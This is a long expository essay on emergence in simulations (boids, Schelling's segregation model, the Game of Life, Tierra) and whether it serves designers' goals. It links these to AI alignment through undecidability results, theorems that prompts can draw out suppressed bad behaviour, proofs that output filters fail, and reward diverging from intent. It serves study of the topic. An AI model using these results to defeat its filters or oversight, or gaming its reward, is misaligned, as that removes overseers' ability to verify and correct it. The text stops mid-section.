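# Emergent behaviour in simulations, and whether it serves the designer's goals

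## What emergence is, and what it would mean for it to serve a designer's goal

Emergence occurs when many parts interact and the whole shows a pattern that none of the parts has alone. A traffic jam, for example, can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Philosophers have argued about the idea since the nineteenth century. Over the past fifty years or so it has also become an experimental subject, because anyone with a computer can write rules for the parts, run them and watch what the whole does. Scientists build such simulations to study cities, markets and animal groups, and engineers use them to develop robot teams and train AI programs.

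People build a simulation with a goal in mind, which they may or may not write into the program. Either way, the interacting parts may do things that nobody planned. Can the builders trust such behaviour to match their goal? Two early models are a good place to start because one person wrote all the rules of each and nothing in either model learns.

### Reynolds's flocks

An animator who wants a flock of birds on screen could plot a path for every bird, but the work is tedious and the birds tend to collide. Craig Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, instead gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in order of precedence:

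1. Avoid collisions with nearby boids.
2. Match the speed and heading of nearby boids.
3. Stay close to nearby boids.

No rule describes the shape or the course of a flock. Each rule produces a request to accelerate, and the program combines the requests to steer the boid. Boids that start near one another soon travel the same way at about the same speed, turn together, and split to pass an obstacle. They can split because the third rule keeps a boid close only to its nearby neighbours, so the boid does not react when the rest of the flock turns away.

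Reynolds's first versions did not behave like this. He began by weighting attraction and repulsion in proportion to distance, as in a spring, and the flock bounced. Switching to the inverse square of the distance made the motion smoother and matched the biologist Brian Partridge's measurements of schooling fish. Another early version pulled every boid towards the centre of the whole flock, so a scattered flock collapsed on one point all at once. Reynolds replaced this with a pull towards the centre of each boid's near neighbours. He had also averaged the three requests. That worked in open air, but in front of a wall, requests to turn left and right cancelled out and the boid kept flying towards it. The final program meets the most urgent request first and divides any remaining acceleration among the others.

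The flocking emerged, but Reynolds also adjusted the program until it did. He compared each version with what he knew of real flocks and changed whatever looked wrong, and this tuning produced the match. He judged the match mostly by eye and acknowledged that its validity was hard to measure objectively. His best evidence was that viewers immediately recognised the motion as flocking. He enjoyed the surprises, but as deadlines approached he spent much of his time on "uncooperative flocks" that did not go where the scene required.

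### Schelling's segregated city

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how far separate decisions about where to live could divide two groups of people. He moved counters by hand rather than using a computer. In his model, a resident with too few neighbours from their own group is discontented and moves to the nearest place with enough of them, without anticipating what others will do next.

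Ten residents in a line, each in group A or group B, are enough to show the mechanism. A resident's neighbours are the two nearest residents on each side (fewer at the ends), and everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be from their own group.

A A B A B B A B A A

The third, fourth, seventh and eighth residents are discontented because each has only one like neighbour out of four. They take turns from the left. The third resident, a B, moves past the A on its right. It now has two As on one side and two Bs on the other, so half its neighbours are Bs. That move also satisfies the fourth resident, who stays put. The seventh, an A, moves past the B on its right, which also satisfies the eighth.

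A A A B B B B A A A

Everyone is now content, after two moves of one step each. Across all ten residents, the share of neighbours who were like the resident rose from 14 out of 34 (41 per cent) to 22 out of 34 (65 per cent), although each resident required only half and none required blocks.

Schelling did the same with 70 residents, 35 from each group in random order, counting four neighbours on each side. Twenty-six were discontented at first. Their moves made eight others discontented, but after a second round everyone was content, and the residents formed six blocks averaging about a dozen each. Now 81.5 per cent of neighbours were alike, and 30 of the 70 residents had no neighbour from the other group. Strict alternation of the two groups would also have met everyone's demand, with exactly half of neighbours alike, but the moves did not produce it.

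He then used a board of 13 by 16 squares, with roughly 30 per cent empty and up to eight neighbours for each resident. When residents demanded that half their neighbours be like them, one run ended with four-fifths to five-sixths of neighbours alike. A second run, with the same starting position but a different order of moves, ended at about 90 per cent. Schelling remarked that the order of moves greatly affects the particular map but has little effect on its character. The size of the demand has a large effect. When residents demanded about one-third, he got only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, compared with four or more when they demanded half. With a higher demand, more residents are discontented at the start, each mover goes to a more uniform district, and each move unsettles more of the people nearby. These effects compound.

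Later researchers mapped the model by computer. Gauvin, Vannimenus and Nadal (2009), in *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model*, varied both the residents' tolerance and the share of empty places, and *Space Matters* (2018) restates their map in round figures. Put beside Schelling's own results, it looks like this:

| Like neighbours demanded | Places empty | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
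| Under 25% | Any share | Mixed city | *Space Matters* |
| About 33% | About 30% | Slight segregation | Schelling |
| 50% | About 30% | Strong segregation | Schelling |
| Over 50% | Over 65% | Uniform groups with wide empty strips between them | *Space Matters* |
| Over 70% | Under 20% | Frozen: everyone discontented, nobody able to move | *Space Matters* |

On a map, the frozen city resembles the tolerant one because both are mixed. The map alone therefore doesn't show what residents want. Gauvin and colleagues found that their measure of segregation was equally low for both cities, so they told them apart by the share of empty places that residents would refuse. Residents refuse every empty place in the frozen city and almost none in the tolerant one.

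Near the threshold, a small change in the share of like neighbours that residents demand can turn a mixed city into a segregated one, or have no effect. Rifaki (2026), in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, ran the model more than 12,500 times with 90 per cent of places filled. The flip from mixed to segregated came at a demand of about 27 or 28 per cent, within a band only about five points wide. A resident with at most eight neighbours can see only 23 different proportions of like neighbours, so the outcome changes in steps. Rifaki proved that if the starting position and the random choices stay the same, every demand between two neighbouring steps produces an identical run, so demands of 26 and 28 per cent, for example, give the same city.

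The rule for moving also matters. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) tests 54 versions of it, many taken from the literature. Only 14 showed the classic result, a single change from mixed to segregated as the demand rises. Another 20 changed back to mixed when the demand became very strict, 10 never segregated, and in the remaining 10 the result depended on how far residents search. The return to mixing is a failure of coordination. If residents accept only fully satisfactory places, a strict demand leaves almost no such places in a random city, and nobody moves. If they accept any empty place, they keep moving indefinitely. If they accept any place better than their current one, strict demands produce segregation again.

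Boke and colleagues also separated two effects of empty places. Empty places give residents room to move, and they also leave residents with fewer neighbours. A resident with few neighbours is more likely to fall short of the demand by chance, so there are more discontented residents to start the process.

All of these belong to the set-up, which is everything the builder fixes before the simulation starts: rules, parameters, starting state, population and run length. Reynolds searched for a set-up that produced what he wanted, while Schelling's successors went through set-ups to find out what each one produces.

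### What counts as emergent

Emergent behaviour, in the sense that fits both models, is a pattern in the whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and is not in the rules of any one part. Philosophers also require emergent things to be "novel" or "irreducible" with respect to the more basic things they arise from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as the shared core of the many definitions, but warns that each of these words is slippery.

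The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defined emergence for simulations. A system's microstate is the condition of all its parts at one moment, such as which resident occupies which square. A macrostate is a property of the whole that the microstates make up, such as the average share of like neighbours. The microdynamic is the rule that leads from one microstate to the next. External conditions are the starting position and any chance events or later inputs that come from outside the rule. A macrostate is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

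Bedau meant this as a fact about which derivations exist. On his account, even a being that calculated infinitely faster than people do would have to go through the steps. Some philosophers object that "cannot be derived except by simulation" describes only the limits of our knowledge, not anything in the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this objection to Wilson and defends a reading on which weak emergence does belong to the world. The dispute matters to anyone who builds simulations, because a missing shortcut may only be one that nobody has found yet. Part of Schelling's model can be worked out by hand, but the rest still has to be simulated. Rifaki calculated how many further moves a single departure should set off on average. For demands up to 32.5 per cent, the result was within about 15 per cent of the simulated figure, but from 37.5 per cent upwards it was about twice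 the simulated figure.

A strongly emergent property of a whole would have a causal power over the parts that does not come from the workings of the parts. Bedau called this "uncomfortably like magic" and could find no flourishing research that used it. It cannot occur in a computer simulation, because the program computes every change from the rules, the current state and the inputs. A flock, for example, influences each boid only through that boid's neighbours.

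In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, took a different approach. Artificial life is the field that builds lifelike systems out of software, robots or chemicals, and they thought its members used the word "emergence" too freely, sometimes in place of an explanation. They offered a test with three conditions:

- **Design.** The designer has described local interactions between the parts in one language.
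- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in a different language.
- **Surprise.** The causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer.

Ronald and colleagues tried the test on four systems. Simulated wasps that build realistic nests by placing bricks according to a table of local patterns passed. Langton's ant also passed. This program flips the colour of each square it lands on and turns left or right depending on that colour. After thousands of moves that look disorderly, it builds a regular "highway" without end. A robot with one routine for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles failed. The roboticist Luc Steels had called its wall-following emergent because neither routine refers to following, but Ronald and colleagues thought that anyone who knew the two routines could work out the result. Reynolds's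 flock had clearly passed in 1987, they wrote, but perhaps no longer did, because computer animators had used the method so widely that it had stopped surprising anyone.

It is odd that, under a definition, a behaviour can stop counting as emergent over time. Bedau's criterion does not depend on the audience in this way, but it is harder to apply because one can seldom prove that no shortcut exists. Both definitions classify a behaviour as either emergent or not; numerical measures came later.

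### Three things a designer may want

None of these definitions involves a purpose. Bedau's criterion concerns how one can derive a pattern, and the surprise test concerns what an observer can predict. A system may satisfy both without doing anything its makers hoped for. The wall-following robot fails the surprise test but still follows the wall. Alignment, the match between what a system does and what its designers wanted, therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that the system's behaviour is emergent.

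To collect that evidence, we need to know what the designers wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. Designers have at least three kinds of goals, and the same behaviour can serve one and defeat another.

Some designers want to explain something. Schelling wanted to show that mild preferences can add up to a harsh result, and the segregated city in his model served that goal very well, though it served none of his residents' wishes in particular, since they would have accepted a mixed one. The model may not explain any actual city. Schelling's ultimate concern was segregation by colour in the United States, yet he left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and he allowed that his own mechanism might rank third behind those two as a social concern. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online research notebook, praises the model as beautiful and profound about outcomes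 that nobody wants, but denies that it has anything to do with how American segregation came about. In one of Schelling's experiments, residents had no objection to the other group, and each wanted only three neighbours of its own kind among the eight surrounding squares. The city separated about as strongly as when residents insisted on half. Since different motives can lead to the same map, a model that reproduces the map has not yet identified the motives.

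Other designers want a simulation to do a particular job. Reynolds needed flocks that entered the picture from the left at a given second and then turned upwards, so a surprise that would have delighted a biologist meant an evening's extra work for him. Free flocking was lifelike but did not follow that path, so he added another urge, towards a target point, and moved the target along the path he wanted.

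A third group wants novelty. In *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, Channon and Damper wanted "novel behaviors beyond our manual design capability". A designer with this goal cannot specify the result in advance without defeating the purpose, so claims of success are hard to check, because almost anything unexpected seems to count. But even this goal rules out some results. Channon and Damper wanted agents of increasing social intelligence, and would have been disappointed by a world of strange but unintelligent creatures.

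### Pressure without a stated objective

A stated objective is the reward, score or instruction that the system actually receives. Many simulations have none, but their behaviour is still constrained.

In Schelling's segregation model, the moving rule selects for uniform neighbourhoods as surely as a score for the whole map would, even though the residents did not ask for them. An arrangement lasts only if no resident has both a reason to move and a place to go. When residents want at least half their neighbours to be like them, a random arrangement almost never meets that condition, and their moves break up mixed neighbourhoods while leaving uniform ones in place. The outcome also depends on the supply of empty places. If there are very few and the residents' demands are strict, the city stays in its initial arrangement.

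Simulated evolution is a plainer case. In a traditional genetic algorithm, the programmer scores each candidate solution and lets the best ones reproduce with small changes, much as a dog breeder does. Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, considered this artificial selection fundamentally inadequate for producing ever more complex behaviour and wanted to use natural selection instead. Under natural selection no one scores the creatures, and the conditions for surviving and reproducing determine which behaviour spreads. The designer sets those conditions, even without having a particular behaviour in mind.

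If a builder states no objective, the simulation's development depends on the rest of the set-up, including the rules, the scarce resources and the conditions under which things persist. Whether these push towards the builder's goal varies from one simulation to another. Reynolds found out by watching his simulation and correcting it. If nobody watches with a goal in mind, nothing in the process makes such corrections.

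### Agents, rewards and language models

In a simulation, an agent is a part that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Boids and Schelling's residents are agents of the simplest kind, which choose by fixed rules. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for agents that also use feedback from the world to adapt how they act.

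The most common way to make an agent adapt is reinforcement learning. The builder defines a reward, a number the program gives the agent after certain actions or events, and the agent adjusts its behaviour over many attempts to collect more of it. The builder writes the reward and the world but no longer writes the behaviour. The reward is a stated objective, and it may differ from the builder's goal. Suppose someone trained boids to flock by rewarding them for every second without a collision. Boids that scattered and never met again would get the maximum reward without forming a flock.

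A language-model agent makes its choices using a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code around it. The harness writes the prompt that describes the situation, passes the model's answer on as an action, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of what has happened, and repeats the process without human intervention. Such agents can be used to simulate human behaviour by having them interact.

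Schelling could list every rule that the residents in his model followed. Someone who fills a simulated town with language-model agents writes the prompts and chooses the tools, but the model also has habits from its training that the builder did not write and cannot list. Those habits can strongly influence what happens in the town from the start, even if it has no stated objective.

### Two links to test

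"Does emergence serve the designer's goal?" is too vague to answer directly, but one can test separately whether the set-up produces the behaviour and whether that behaviour serves the goal.

A builder can test how a set-up leads to a behaviour by running it many times from different random starts, then changing one item at a time and running it again. If the behaviour keeps its character across the random starts, the set-up produces it dependably. If it disappears when the builder changes a detail that seemed unimportant, a claim about what emerges is really a claim about that detail. Boke and colleagues tested Schelling's model this way, and three-quarters of their versions showed the classic pattern only partly or not at all. *Space Matters* also found that in several configurations the initial layout of dense and sparse districts affected the outcome as much as the parameters did.

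To show that a behaviour serves a designer's goal, someone has to state the goal, preferably before the run, and choose a measure that could show it wasn't met. Reynolds had a goal, but his measure, how the result looked to a viewer, was weak. Schelling had a precise measure, the share of like neighbours, and two possible goals. By that measure, he succeeded in showing that mild preferences can segregate a city. The measure is of little help in judging whether he explained segregation in American cities, because the dispute is about real cities and the measure was taken only in the model.

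Either link can hold without the other. A predictable pattern may be useless to the simulation's designer, and a useful one may have appeared in a single run by chance. Repeating the simulation helps rule out chance, but a guarantee is stronger than a good record in the observed runs, because it holds for every run its assumptions allow. Rifaki's proof that demands of 26 and 28 per cent give the same city is a guarantee. It assumes eight neighbours, a fixed starting position and fixed random choices, and it covers only the link from set-up to behaviour, not whether anyone should want that city. A method that settled even this one link for all simulations would be very valuable, but it runs into a mathematical obstacle, undecidability, which arises even in a simulation as simple as the Game of Life.

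## The Game of Life: why no general method can foretell every simulation

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at once according to a rule about their neighbours. The mathematician John Conway devised it at Cambridge around 1970. The grid is endless, each cell is either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours. The player chooses which cells are live at the start and after that only watches. At each move:

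- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- any other live cell dies;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

Here are four moves of a pattern with five live cells, shown as #:

```
Start      Move 1     Move 2     Move 3     Move 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
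. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

On the first move, the top cell and the bottom-left cell die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours, so they stay live. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and become live, one at the left end of the second row and the other below the middle of the bottom row. After four moves the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. Conway called it a glider. Cells in Life don't move and the rules don't include movement, so the glider's movement is emergent.

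### What Conway wanted from the rules

Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, introduced Life to the readers of *Scientific American* and listed Conway's three aims:

1. No starting pattern should have a simple proof that it grows without limit.
2. Some patterns should nevertheless appear to grow without limit.
3. Some simple patterns should change for a long time before they die out, become still or begin to repeat.

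Conway found suitable rules by trial and error, much as Reynolds tuned his flocks. *The Game of Life*, a Stanford University course page, quotes an account of Conway and his students moving poker chips, coins and shells around on squared paper until births and deaths balanced.

Conway got the unpredictability he wanted. A row of five live cells turns into four "blinkers", bars of three cells that flip between horizontal and vertical. A row of six dies out, and a row of seven becomes four stable "beehives". A row of ten becomes an oscillator that repeats every 15 moves, while rows of fourteen and fifteen die out. Conway had followed one pattern of only five cells for 460 moves and still did not know how it would end.

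Conway wrongly conjectured that no finite pattern could grow for ever, and offered $50 to the first person to prove or disprove this by the end of 1970. Gardner mentioned that a "gun", a pattern that repeatedly fires off gliders, would disprove it. Bill Gosper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one that November. Every 30 moves, Gosper's gun returns to its original state and has released another five-cell glider, which flies away and never comes back, so the population grows without end.

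That is also a simple proof of unlimited growth, so the gun went against Conway's first aim as well as disproving his conjecture. But Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* reports, from a source its editors consider weak, that Conway later gave a different motive. He said he had wanted a "universal" cellular automaton, one that can carry out any computation. If so, the gun served his goal, because it is the main component of a computer built inside Life.

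### A computer made of gliders

The construction needs only gliders, guns and a few stable objects:

1. A stream of gliders carries a message. At each regular interval a glider is either present, which stands for 1, or missing, which stands for 0.
2. Two gliders that meet at a right angle with the right timing destroy each other.
3. To reverse a message, the builder aims a gun's unbroken stream across it. Each glider in the message destroys one from the gun, and each gap lets one past. The message 1 0 1 1 0 comes out as 0 1 0 0 1. Engineers call this a NOT gate.
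4. To combine messages A and B, the builder reverses A and then crosses the result with B. A glider in B survives only where the reversed A has a gap, which is where A itself had a glider. What remains of B is 1 only where A and B were both 1. This is an AND gate.
5. NOT and AND gates are enough to make any logic circuit, and so the processor of a computer.
6. For memory, the builder uses a block, a stable square of four live cells. Certain groups of gliders push a block away from the machine and others pull it closer, so its distance can store a number. The grid is endless, so the number can be as large as the program needs.

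With unlimited memory, a pattern in Life can run any program that a computer can run. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of how hard various games are to solve, cites the book *Winning Ways* for the original argument and reports that Paul Rendell later built an explicit Turing machine in Life. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a fixed program and an unlimited tape for memory.

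The builder can also design the machine so that, when the program finishes, it releases gliders that destroy every part of it and leave the grid empty.

### Questions that no method can always answer

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single method answers it correctly in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved this of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose someone had a checker that was always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the result is "stops", the program loops forever, and if the result is "never stops", it stops at once. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can always be right.

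The self-erasing computer is a Life pattern that dies out if and only if its program stops. A method that could tell, for every pattern, whether it ever dies out would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Running a pattern for long enough will show that it dies out, if it does, but running it will not by itself prove that it never will.

Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. One example, from *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), is whether an AI agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting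 (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

Rice's theorem applies to the property "this simulation always does what its designer wants". Suppose a simulation has this property, and its designer has stated exactly what they want. Someone could add an unrelated background calculation, with an instruction to do something unwanted if the calculation ever finishes. The altered simulation would always do what its designer wants only if the calculation never finishes. A method that could tell whether any given simulation has the property could therefore solve the halting problem. The argument already assumes that the designer has stated the goal perfectly, so a better statement of it would not help.

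A designer may choose the rules of a world rather than a pattern or program to run in it. Jarkko Kari proved a version of Rice's theorem for this case in 1994. The limit set of a cellular automaton contains every arrangement that can still appear after any number of moves, however large. Kari showed that all non-trivial properties of limit sets are undecidable. For example, no general method can tell from a cellular automaton's rules whether every starting arrangement will end as the same blank grid.

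### Proofs about particular systems

A designer needs an answer about one program, not a method that works for all of them. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule out such an answer, and it can be easy to find. For the glider gun, 30 moves of observation and one line of reasoning are enough to predict its whole future. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he grants that they can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses.

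Mathematicians are still proving general facts about Life. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) found two finite patterns, the second of which is the first turned by 90 degrees. Each can still appear after any number of moves, but however far apart the two are, they cannot appear together on the same grid after enough moves. The proof works backwards in time. If the first pattern is on the grid now, it must also have been there two moves ago, in the same place, with a vertical strip of fixed cells running through it. The strip gets longer the further back one looks. The turned pattern requires a horizontal strip in the same way. Far enough back, the two strips cross and require different states for the same cell, which is impossible.

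A computer checked two local steps of this proof, and ordinary deduction covers the rest. The result answers a question that Salo and Törmä asked in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (2022). The proof applies to infinitely many arrangements, but Rice's theorem rules out a routine that would always find such a proof when designers need one.

### The cost of checking everything

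Real computers have limited memory, so undecidability does not strictly apply to them. On a board of 20 by 20 cells, Life has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 10¹²⁰. Each arrangement leads to exactly one next arrangement, so every run must eventually repeat an arrangement and then cycle. To find out whether a pattern dies out, one can run it until the board is empty or an arrangement repeats. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) makes this point for any finite network of cells, and adds that the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

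This is usually practical for a single starting arrangement, since most patterns settle, but checking every arrangement is impractical. A computer that examined a billion billion arrangements per second would need about 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

A cleverer method might avoid going through them all, but probably not in every case. According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, deciding whether a pattern dies out is still "PSPACE-complete" inside a limited region. Such problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for them. Limiting the region therefore makes general prediction possible in principle, but often still impractical.

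### Systems that are easy to check

Designers can also restrict themselves to systems they know how to check. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems so that they always halt. They assume someone has already written a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A simple neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If its input is L bits long, it has 2^L possible inputs, and one could run the network on each and apply the judge to the input and output. This would show whether every output is acceptable, but it takes far too long unless L is small.

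Their less demanding option is to apply the judge while the system is in use. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a standard one that the judge accepts. Every returned output then passes, though the system runs more slowly and may be less accurate.

An agent complicates this because it runs a model in a loop, which may never produce a final output for the judge to examine. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a gentler method, which subtracts from the system's reward a penalty that grows with time and eventually exceeds any reward it could earn. The counter is more dependable because it works whatever the system does, whereas the penalty relies on the system actually maximising its score.

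Halting is not enough to make alignment decidable. For example, a program could take any whole number n, run a second program for n steps and then stop, giving an unacceptable output only if the second program has finished by then. The first program halts on every input, but determining whether it ever gives an unacceptable output would require solving the halting problem for the second. The inputs must therefore be limited too, as in Melo and colleagues' example of L bits. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, but only makes it possible to decide whether it is.

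Many simulations already meet both conditions, because the builder fixes the size of the world, the population and the number of moves. The remaining obstacles are the computation needed for checking and the work of writing the judge, which would be hard for Reynolds's flocks and harder still for a designer who wants novelty.

Gumbau Mezquita replied to Melo and colleagues in June 2026 that the problem returns in another form even when machines are finite and always halt. Exhaustive search can check any single finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no method can decide which statements hold in all finite systems. A certificate for a machine may therefore no longer apply once the machine rewrites its own code. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no general method can predict whether a property will survive the next rewrite, and concludes that lasting certification is possible only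 for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

The proof does not fully support the conclusion. For example, a program that switches forever between two versions, both already checked, never stops changing, yet its safety is easy to certify. As with Rice's theorem, the proof rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but a builder may still be able to prove that a particular one is safe.

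### Training and filtering language models

Those who doubt that anyone can guarantee alignment also point to results about language models. These results matter for simulations whose agents run on such models, but they depend on their own assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two components:

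P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of the ill-behaved one before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt shifts the shares, because text that is more typical of one component gives that component more weight in what follows. Wolf and colleagues assume that α is above zero, that the components differ by at least a certain amount, β, in each sentence, and that the ill-behaved component remains bad whatever the prompt. They prove that some prompt will then bring the model's average behaviour to within any chosen margin, ε, of the ill-behaved level. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

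(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because of the logarithm, rarity gives little protection. Making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only about 7/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at roughly 20 for one behaviour of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, which makes the addition about a third of a sentence.

The theorem applies to models whose weights stay fixed during use. It does not rule out preventing the behaviour by limiting the length of prompts, steering a model's internal workings as it runs, or training the model until the behaviour is gone altogether, so that α is zero. Real models also may not divide into such components. Wolf and colleagues could not extract any, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins. The theorem shows that a harmful prompt exists, but not how often a user, or another agent in a simulation, would write one by accident.

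A designer might instead leave the model unchanged and filter its outputs. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine filters that judge outputs by their meaning. They apply Rice's theorem to outputs that contain programs, but concede that it does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They therefore add a second theorem for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer with any reversible code, and that the filter has no information about which codes the reader can undo. Any text might then stand for any other, so a filter that judges by meaning must accept everything or reject everything.

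One way to avoid this problem is to permit only outputs from a list approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues consider this very restrictive for a general assistant. The restriction matters less in a simulation where agents choose from a fixed menu of actions, because the surrounding program can ignore anything not on the menu. This approach would not help with agents that talk freely to one another.

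*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to set but take a long time to solve by any method. On that assumption, the paper proves that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A similar theorem shows that for any model, one can construct another whose outputs count as harmful by some measure, though no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's.

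Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. However, they built the models specially for their proofs and accept that such models may behave in contrived ways, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. Their proofs show that filters fail for some models, though not for every model, which is a reason not to rely on a filter alone. The proofs do not rule out methods that inspect a model's internal workings.

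### Proofs between simulated agents

In *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, Marks (2024) treats a language model as a simulator that can produce agents, which may in turn simulate further agents. Could one of these agents prove, by inspecting another's design, that the other will pursue the same goal?

Suppose an agent creates a second agent that acts only after proving that the action serves the goal. To approve the design, the creator has to prove that whatever the second agent proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the creator would have to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. No consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the "Löbian obstacle", after the logician Martin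 Löb. Marks concludes from it that alignment between simulated agents cannot be proved this way.

The argument covers only agents that act on formal proofs in a closed, deterministic world that they know completely. Language-model agents do not choose their actions this way. A creator with stronger axioms than its creation could prove the creation's reasoning sound, but each new generation would then need weaker axioms than the last. The argument also does not rule out a person outside the simulation proving something about the agents in it.

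Marks's alternative is an informal test in which a simpler, shorter version of the simulation runs first. An evaluator examines the result, and the full version runs only if the evaluator approves. Marks recognises that the evaluator may be too weak, and that behaviour may change abruptly in the more complex version. Life shows that very small differences can matter. Gardner reports that seven live cells in the shape of an H soon settle, but the same pattern with its centre cell moved up by one keeps changing for 173 moves.

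### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Großmann (2026) brings the recent results together in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They show that verifying even simple properties of it can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Agarwal shows that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify a system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs.

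These results describe the worst case, and Großmann acknowledges that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. He still considers the worst case the right standard for a general guarantee, because rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. That is a good reason for caution with a widely used product, but it matters less to a researcher who runs a simulation fifty times on a closed computer and can discard a bad run.

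Großmann also discusses a counter-proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues put forward in 2024. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann objects that an accurate model is a lot to assume when the world is open and changing. This objection is much weaker inside a simulation, because the builders wrote the world's rules and can read them. The specification is still difficult there, because the builders have to describe what they want so completely that no behaviour can meet the description and still disappoint them.

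## Digital evolution: organisms that found what their makers had not intended

Researchers in digital evolution have known for decades how hard it is to describe a goal completely. They let small programs, or designs for creatures and robots, evolve inside a computer. Evolution requires copying, random changes to the copies (mutation), and something that makes certain variants leave more copies than others (selection).

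Channon and Damper distinguished between artificial and natural selection in digital evolution. Engineers mostly use artificial selection, in which a fitness function scores the programs. In natural selection, programs compete for memory and processor time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprises from both.

### Tierra

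The ecologist Thomas Ray chose not to score his programs because he wanted them to evolve "structures or processes that were not designed-in or preconceived by the creator" (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). He thought that breeding towards a formula could never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms could find only ways of living that the formula's author had imagined.

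His simulation, Tierra, is a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program owns a stretch of it. Only the owner can write there, but any program can read or run another's code. The programs take turns on the processor. When the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that make many errors are deleted sooner. Tierra also flips a random bit about once in every 10,000 instructions executed, and more often during copying.

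Ray wrote a single program, the "ancestor", which has 80 instructions and does nothing but reproduce:

1. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free stretch of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which copies the whole program one instruction at a time.
4. It releases the copy, which begins to run independently, and returns to step 2.

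The markers are short patterns of ones and zeros. The pattern 1110 marks the end of the program, and 1100 marks the start of the copying routine. When a program needs a routine, it gives a pattern instead of an address. Tierra searches the surrounding memory for the nearest match and continues from there.

A mutation in one bit can turn 1100 into 1110. The program then finds its "end" at the start of the copying routine, calculates a length of 45 instead of 80, and produces an offspring with no copying routine. It cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls the missing routine, Tierra searches beyond the offspring's borders, and if an ancestor lies within a few hundred instructions, the ancestor's routine makes the copy. Ray called these short programs parasites. They usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

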